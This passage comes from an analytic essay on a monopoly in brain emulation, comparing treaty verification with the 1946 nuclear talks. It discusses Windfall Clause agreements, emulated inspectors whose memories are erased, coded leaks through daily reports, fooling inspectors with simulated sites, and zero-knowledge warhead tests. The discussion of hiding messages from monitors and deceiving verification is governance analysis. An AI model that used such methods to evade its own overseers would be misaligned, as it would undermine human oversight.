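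Emulation could also weaken the argument as it applies to individuals. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on collaboration in Bostrom's book, suggests that extra wealth might keep its value if people could buy more time with it, instead of entertainment they had no time for. An emulated person could buy time by paying for more years of computing, a faster speed or another copy, and so might never feel rich enough to share.

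### Several partners

Having several partners instead of one rival would help the holder make a believable promise. Suppose it could gain 5 by cheating one of five partners, and each of the other four could respond by withdrawing cooperation worth 2 to the holder. If all four did, the holder would lose 8, more than it gained. If only two did, it would lose 4 and still be better off. Countries often ignore violations that do not threaten them, so the promise would be believable only if enough partners seemed willing to act together. Partners that made chips or chip-making machines would have the most to withhold.

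More partners would make the file harder to protect. If each partner had a 5% chance of letting it leak in a given year, ten partners would have about a 40% chance of at least one leak that year. The holder would also find it hard to charge every partner for the full technology, because the first to receive it could sell copies to the rest. It would probably keep the file to itself and offer a large group of rivals goods, income and votes instead.

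A coalition that left out the main rival could also make that rival more afraid, because it would face the holder and all its partners together.

### Agreements made before anyone has won

Before anyone has emulated a person, each country could win or be left behind. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment of the veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. They argue that most parties would gain from something like insurance, with the winner sharing part of its earnings. Their paper is about AI, but the reasoning fits any technology that one country might get first.

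In a simple example, two countries have equal chances in a race whose winner earns 100 and whose loser earns nothing. Each values wealth by its square root, so 100 is worth 10 to it and 36 is worth 6. Without an agreement, each can expect an average of 5. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 36, the winner keeps 64, which is worth 8, and the loser's 36 is worth 6. The average rises to 7, so both should sign. After the race, however, the winner would get 8 by paying and 10 by keeping everything, so it would refuse to pay.

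A country in this example would sign if it put its chance of winning at 75% or less. If each country put its chance at 80%, neither would sign, though they could not both be right. If a country cared equally about every unit, as it might when comparing its power with a rival's, it would sign only if it put its chance at 50% or less. The favourite would then refuse, so early agreements are most likely when nobody is clearly ahead and governments worry more about being poor than about being second.

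The guide to Bostrom's chapter notes that starting early is difficult because governments do not yet see the project as important. It also includes comments by Miles Brundage, who objects that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve quickly. Brundage thinks a secretive international project makes less sense if progress is slow and incremental. Progress on emulation might well be, since Schons expects it to take decades. Governments would then have plenty of time to negotiate, but they would also see the leaders emerging and lose the uncertainty that gave them a reason to sign.

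### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) works out an early agreement for AI companies in some detail. A company that signed would commit to giving away part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output. In the paper's illustrative version, a company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%. A company with profits of 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. One with profits of 50% of world output, which is closer to what people fear from a monopoly on emulation, would give away about 44%.

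Signing would cost a company almost nothing while such profits remained unlikely, and could immediately bring goodwill from employees, customers and governments. The cost would rise once a company thought it could win, so O'Keefe and colleagues call their project time-sensitive. They add that a company's willingness to sign is, if anything, evidence that it does not expect to win soon. For the same reason, a government that had secretly made a breakthrough might refuse to sign, which would warn the others.

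The Windfall Clause includes small payments before profits become enormous. These payments would get the company used to paying, show that the arrangement works, and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues also try to prevent evasion, for example by counting the profits of subsidiaries. They concede that a signatory rich enough to owe large sums would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might defeat lawsuits or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. To counter this, they suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company, or access to any AI that would help the company in court.

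A government with a monopoly on emulation would be harder to bind than a company, because no higher court could force it to pay. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested an agreement under which any state whose output exceeded, say, 90% of the world's would share the excess equally among everyone. By then, the other states would have less than a tenth of the world's output with which to enforce the agreement. A threshold of 30% would let them act while they still had about 70%, though more countries might worry about having to pay.

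In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack identify two problems. Companies need a reason to join, and others need a reason to believe them. They use a model of competition between AI developers to argue that a well-designed clause could overcome both. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, notes that even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of the proposed clause's threshold.

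The Windfall Clause shares money but leaves control of the technology with the winner, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. Signing might also put a company at a disadvantage during the race, because investors would prefer companies that kept all their profits. Countries would face a milder version of this problem, since their taxpayers would be paying for gains that foreigners would share.

An early agreement would be easier to keep if countries delivered part of it before the race ended. They could jointly map brains and record brain activity in living animals, and give every member a complete copy of the data and software. Nobody would be giving up a monopoly, because none of this could emulate a person yet, and the eventual winner could not take the copies back. If brain data are still the main obstacle when someone succeeds, the other members would already have most of what they needed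 to follow, and the winner's lead might be short. Much of this research is open today, so governments would mainly have to agree to keep it open as it became more valuable. But a dictatorship or a criminal group could follow the winner just as quickly.

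## Would cheap inspection by emulated people have removed the obstacles of 1946?

Emulated inspectors who forgot what they had seen could have removed most of the Soviet fear of exposure and ended the shortage of good inspectors. They would also have made it easier to agree on who went first, but would have helped less in finding hidden plants. They could not have made other countries punish a violator or persuaded Stalin to give up his bomb. The idea takes up one paragraph of Shulman's 2010 paper, and nobody has tested it. It also requires both countries to have emulations already, but a rival facing a monopoly would not have them.

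### How an inspection would work

Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other and want to restrict a dangerous technology. Each has a government made up of copies from its own group of emulations. They set up joint inspection teams, whose members are copies of people that one side or the other trusts. An inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read, and which protects the people inside it from tampering.
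2. The team enters the inspected country, and all its members examine the same feeds from cameras and instruments.
3. The team reports in short messages that everyone can read.
4. Any member who suspects cheating can warn the outside world through a separate channel, without asking the others.
5. At regular intervals the program returns the members to a saved state from before the visit, so they no longer know what they saw.

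Each step blocks a way of cheating. A member could hide a list of targets in a long message. If the team could speak only as a group, members from the inspected country could stop an accusation. Without the return to a saved state, members from other countries would go home knowing where its army was weak. Shulman concludes that a country could admit such teams without fearing that anyone would use their knowledge to attack it, except as punishment for breaking the treaty.

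Even short messages can reveal a target's location. The Soviet Union contained about 2.2 billion squares of land 100 metres across, and 32 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of them. A member who could choose between two harmless phrases in each daily report, using a code memorized before the visit, could reveal one target in about a month. The reports would therefore need fixed wording and fixed times, so that the only other signal a member could send would be a false alarm, which everyone would notice.

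### The inspection example with one number changed

In the earlier invented example, the holder needs a 70% chance of catching a secret program. Each 10 points of detection reduces the inspected state's security by 1 unit, and the state will tolerate a loss of 5. If inspectors who forget what they saw cut the loss to 0.2 units per 10 points, 70% detection would reduce its security by 1.4 units, and even full inspection by only 2.

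| Security cost of each 10 points | Cost of 70% detection | Cost of full inspection | Within the tolerance of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 7 | 10 | Neither |
| 0.7 units | 4.9 | 7 | 70% only |
| 0.5 units | 3.5 | 5 | Both, just |
| 0.2 units | 1.4 | 2 | Both |

The scheme could therefore leak quite a lot and still make a deal possible, because a 30% cut in the cost would be enough for the 70% the holder needs.

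However, an average loss of 0.2 units could arise in two ways. The teams might always give away a fifth of what human inspectors would, or they might usually give away nothing, but one time in five the erasure fails and everything gets out. In both cases the inspected state loses 2 units on average from full inspection, but in the second it runs a 20% risk of losing 10, twice what it can tolerate. A cautious government would refuse. The risk of a complete failure would have to be very small, and the inspected state would have to believe that it was.

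Erasing the team would achieve nothing if a second copy survived or if a hidden recorder had also received the camera feeds. As a crude safeguard, the inspected state could keep the team's computer in a shielded room with one line out for messages, and destroy the computer after the visit. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, this would mean scrapping $400 million of hardware per inspector, or $400,000 if computing became a thousand times cheaper. A government might accept the lower cost for occasional visits.

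The team's movements could also reveal the location of a Soviet plant, which was itself a secret in 1946. A team that went straight there would point it out to anyone watching, so the teams would have to visit many ordinary places as well.

### What it would have changed in 1946

Suppose that both countries had had emulations in 1946, and that the teams had worked as Shulman describes.

Emulated inspectors would have removed most of the Soviet fear of exposing secrets. A team could have seen how badly the war had damaged the Soviet economy and then had that memory erased. Shils guessed that Soviet leaders also disliked the idea of foreigners mixing with their citizens, and a team inside a sealed computer would have met very few of them. The United States would have gained too, since the consultants thought Americans would hate having foreigners pry into their industry. Soviet members of a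 team at Oak Ridge would have forgotten how the plant worked. But Stalin would have had to believe that the memories were really erased, and he distrusted far simpler arrangements.

The number of inspectors would have stopped being an obstacle once computers were cheap. The consultants wanted 300 for a single diffusion plant. In the text reproduced by Atomic Archive, they also said that the controlling body had to know the operations as thoroughly as the operators did, and they called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". With emulation, a government could have found one willing expert and made 300 copies, all rested. At the prices above, the copies would have cost $120 billion at first and $120 million after a thousandfold fall.

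The number of inspectors turned out to matter less than the consultants feared, though. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, counts only about 100 inspectors for the whole Chemical Weapons Convention. It reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or between two and three per facility.

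Undeclared sites would have remained a problem, although a smaller one. Gromyko would have had less reason to be vague about whether inspectors could search for secret plants, but they would still have had to look in the right places. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. However, all the weapons programs involved came to light or ended before they produced a bomb.

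Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 places large enough to hide a plant. Inspectors who visit 100 at random each year have a 1% chance of finding a hidden plant that year, while inspectors who visit 5,000 have a 50% chance. Emulation would cheaply supply the inspectors' minds, but not the vehicles, cameras and robots they would need to visit 5,000 places.

Shulman's more drastic answer is that the teams would observe and test every citizen. This might well uncover a secret plant, since people have to build and run it, but it goes far beyond anything Baruch requested. With roughly 170 million Soviet citizens, even one inspector per hundred would have cost $680 billion at the lower price. A government that feared a few hundred foreigners in its factories would hardly have welcomed 1.7 million of them watching its population, even if they forgot what they saw.

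Inspection by emulated people would have made the order of concessions much easier to settle. In the earlier example of a staged exchange, the holder did better to stop after the survey, when its monopoly and the secrets it had learned were worth 14 together, than to complete an agreement worth 12. If the surveyors gave away only a fifth as much, stopping would be worth 10.8, and the holder would do better to complete the agreement. The two sides could then do the whole survey at once. The rival would also have less reason to worry about a last bomb that nobody could divide.

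This works only if the holder wants the agreement for the safety it brings. If part of the 12 came from learning the rival's secrets, surveyors who forgot what they saw would make the agreement worth less to the holder, which might not sign. Some American officials probably valued the survey partly for what they would learn from it about the Soviet Union.

Emulated inspectors could also have started work sooner, which would have strengthened the Soviet proposal of 1948 that the ban and the control system begin together. Finding and training staff would have taken much of the time needed to set up control. With trained copies available, setup might have taken only the months needed to build and check the equipment, about as long as destroying the bombs.

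The teams of emulated inspectors would have done little to ensure a response to a proven violation, and they might have made violations harder to prove. If inspectors carried nothing out of a site but an alarm, other governments would have only that alarm to go on. An alarm raised by members from both countries would be very convincing, since some of them would be accusing their own government. But a government would choose copies whose loyalty it had tested, and they would probably keep quiet about its violations. An alarm from the other side's members alone would look like an ordinary accusation.

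Shulman's exception suggests a penalty that would not need a vote. The program could lock away the team's memories and release them if the country broke the treaty, so a country that cheated would lose its secrecy. But someone would have to decide when to unlock them. The accusing side could invent a violation to get the secrets if it could unlock them alone, and the accused side would never agree if its consent were required. Neutral governments could decide, as in the proposal to split an encryption key among them, but they would then be able to expose either country.

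Better inspection could not have removed Stalin's wish for the bomb. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspection leaks nothing, but only because the other side can offer the arming state enough to keep it unarmed. Truman would have had to give Stalin roughly what Stalin could expect to win once he had a bomb, perhaps over Germany or Iran. Truman would probably not have offered that much, and Stalin might not have accepted it.

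### How a country could fool the inspectors

The published program would protect the inspectors' minds, but not the cameras that supply their images. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe an imaginary company that develops an emulated woman called Emma. The company repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, watches what she does, and erases her memory when it dislikes the result. They argue that such treatment would be gravely wrong, and the same objection applies to a treaty that resets its inspectors. A dishonest government could also use this trick to show an inspection team a simulated factory with nothing to hide.

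Human inspectors are harder to fool in this way because they can walk around and touch things. Emulated inspectors would need something similar, such as a robot carrying sealed sensors that both sides had examined. They could then make unpredictable demands, such as weighing one barrel picked at random or opening a particular valve. To deceive them, the host government would have to simulate the right response to each demand immediately, which would be difficult but perhaps not impossible with thousands of emulated engineers.

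Returning the team to a saved state would also help a government that cheats. The same people would arrive each time with no memory of the last visit, so a trick that worked once would probably work again. The inspected government would already have copies of the team members it supplied. If it also obtained copies of the others, it could rehearse the visit thousands of times and keep the deception that worked best. The teams would need to change their members often and use random numbers from an outside source, so that a rehearsal did not match the real visit.

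Inspectors whose memories are reset cannot learn from their work, so they could easily fall behind the science, as the consultants of 1946 had feared. A team could raise the alarm if it uncovered a new method of cheating, but if it only noticed something odd, it would lose the clue at the next reset. The teams could leave notes for their successors in a sealed store in the inspected country, but the store would gradually fill with that country's secrets, and the transparency-security trade-off would return, though probably in a milder form.

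The emulated inspectors would also need computers that both sides trusted. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms control talks. Each trusted its own chips but feared that the other's spies would slip something into the design. Each country could instead build its own machine, and the same team could run on both, starting from the same saved state and receiving the same data. The two runs should then give the same result, so two different reports would reveal tampering.

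That would not rule out a hidden recorder in the foreign machine, so the inspected country would want the shielded room. The inspecting country would worry about who guarded the room, because guards could open the computer and question or alter the people inside. An international staff might guard it instead, but could use its control of the inspectors to take power.

If the treaty restricted emulation itself, it would be harder to inspect than a uranium plant. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) make this point about AI research, which needs only skilled people and computers, so checking an agreement would mean "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both. Inspectors would have even less to monitor once a country had the emulation file. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what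 it is computing without special tools.

Chips would be easier to find than files. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a secret project with thousands of emulated people, because it would need many buildings and a lot of electricity, but a poor chance of finding a project with only one. Shulman and Armstrong add that a country that cheats on a nuclear agreement can be punished afterwards, but one that secretly achieved very rapid progress might be strong enough to withstand punishment. Inspectors would therefore have to find a project while it was still small.

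### Methods that confirm a fact without revealing it

Researchers have already worked on a narrower version of the problem, which is how an inspector can confirm that the objects a country is dismantling are real nuclear warheads when the country cannot let anyone see the design. Most proposals use an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only whether it passes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, object that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and difficult to certify. The country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it is not rigged.

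Their method borrows from the zero-knowledge proof, a technique in cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Glaser (2015) set out the steps in a talk at Los Alamos:

1. The host provides a reference warhead, which both sides accept as genuine, and the item to be tested.
2. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead's image.
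3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which item.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each item and adds to the counts already in the detectors.

If the item matches the negative, every detector ends up with about the same count, and the inspector sees a blank image. Suppose each detector's total should be 5,000, and the reference warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through at a certain spot. The host loads a count of 3,800 into the detector there. If the host has removed material from the test item and 2,000 neutrons get through, the count reaches 5,800 and the inspector sees the difference.

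A dishonest host could load one set with the negative of the fake, so that the fake also produced a blank image. But the host does not know where the inspector will put that set. Half the time it goes behind the real warhead, and the mismatch reveals the cheating. The chance of cheating undetected five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Glaser gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

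*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) showed by calculation that the method could reliably reveal missing material while giving away no information. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues then built a working system, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, it could compare objects without revealing sensitive information. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the method as part procedure and part physical apparatus. Sound mathematics would therefore not be enough if someone could tamper with the detectors.

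The method also depends on the reference warhead being real, and it cannot show whether the country has other warheads in a bunker. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a prototype for tracking warheads, has the same limit. A country would record its warheads in cryptographic commitments, which, like sealed envelopes, fix the contents without showing them. It could then prove that it was complying with a treaty without revealing sensitive details. The prototype includes a Russian standard for scrambling data and combines methods so that neither side has to rely on the other's alone. It has run only in simulation, and its designers still have to extend it to more than two countries and study how China and India manage their warheads.

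Similar techniques exist for computing. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing anything but the result. This could help police a treaty on emulation, since a country might prove that a data center was doing permitted work without opening the center's files. It would not reveal a data center that the country had not declared.

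The warhead test has an important advantage over emulated inspectors, because nobody records the secret. Emulated inspectors learn the secrets, and the inspected country has to trust that the program will erase them. An emulated team is in effect an information barrier with people inside it, and it has the same certification problems. But the warhead test can check only what it was built to check, while an emulated inspector can notice a new road into a forest, or a manager who avoids one door, and go and look. The best arrangement might use physical tests for warheads, proofs for computer records, and emulated inspectors for searches, where judgement matters most.

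### The rival has no emulations

Shulman's scheme begins after the most difficult part of a technology monopoly is over. Both countries in it already have emulations, so both can supply inspectors whose loyalty they know and engineers who can check the program, while a rival facing a monopoly has neither.

The holder could scan volunteers from the rival's country and put them on the inspection team, but it could also alter them or make secret copies. Publishing the code would not rule this out, because the rival's programmers could read it but could not run an emulation of someone they knew and check whether it matched that person. They would also be examining a technology that only the holder had experience with.

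The holder would also have a reason to hesitate, because inspecting the rival's laboratories would mean sending working emulations into the rival's country. The rival could steal the file from them, just as it could from any other machine placed there. Inspection intended to make sharing safe might therefore give the technology away before sharing was safe.

The two countries could start with an unequal arrangement, with the holder sending emulated teams to the rival and the rival sending living inspectors to the holder. The living inspectors would remember what they saw, but a holder far enough ahead might not mind. The rival could shield the teams' computers and destroy them after each visit, so it would not have to rely on the holder's word about the erasure. This would protect the rival's secrets reasonably well but would not protect the file, because the rival's own staff would control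 the room. The holder could avoid that danger by using only older methods at first, such as living inspectors and physical tests, but it would then face the same difficulties as the negotiators of 1946.

A limited transfer would be more equal. If a joint team needed five members from each side, the rival could run its five on about 100,000 GPUs, by Schons' estimate. The holder could give it that many chips, along with the file and the scanning methods. The rival could then choose and scan its own inspectors but would have too few chips to staff an economy with copies. The holder would face the same risk as under any other plan to hand over the file and ration the chips, and would have to accept it before the joint teams made their first visit.

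Shulman and Armstrong also mention that a power with a decisive advantage in AI could use its early systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else. A holder of emulation could do the same with its own emulated inspectors. It would not need its rival's consent or have to share anything, and the rival would live under the kind of control that the Soviet Union had feared from the Atomic Development Authority.
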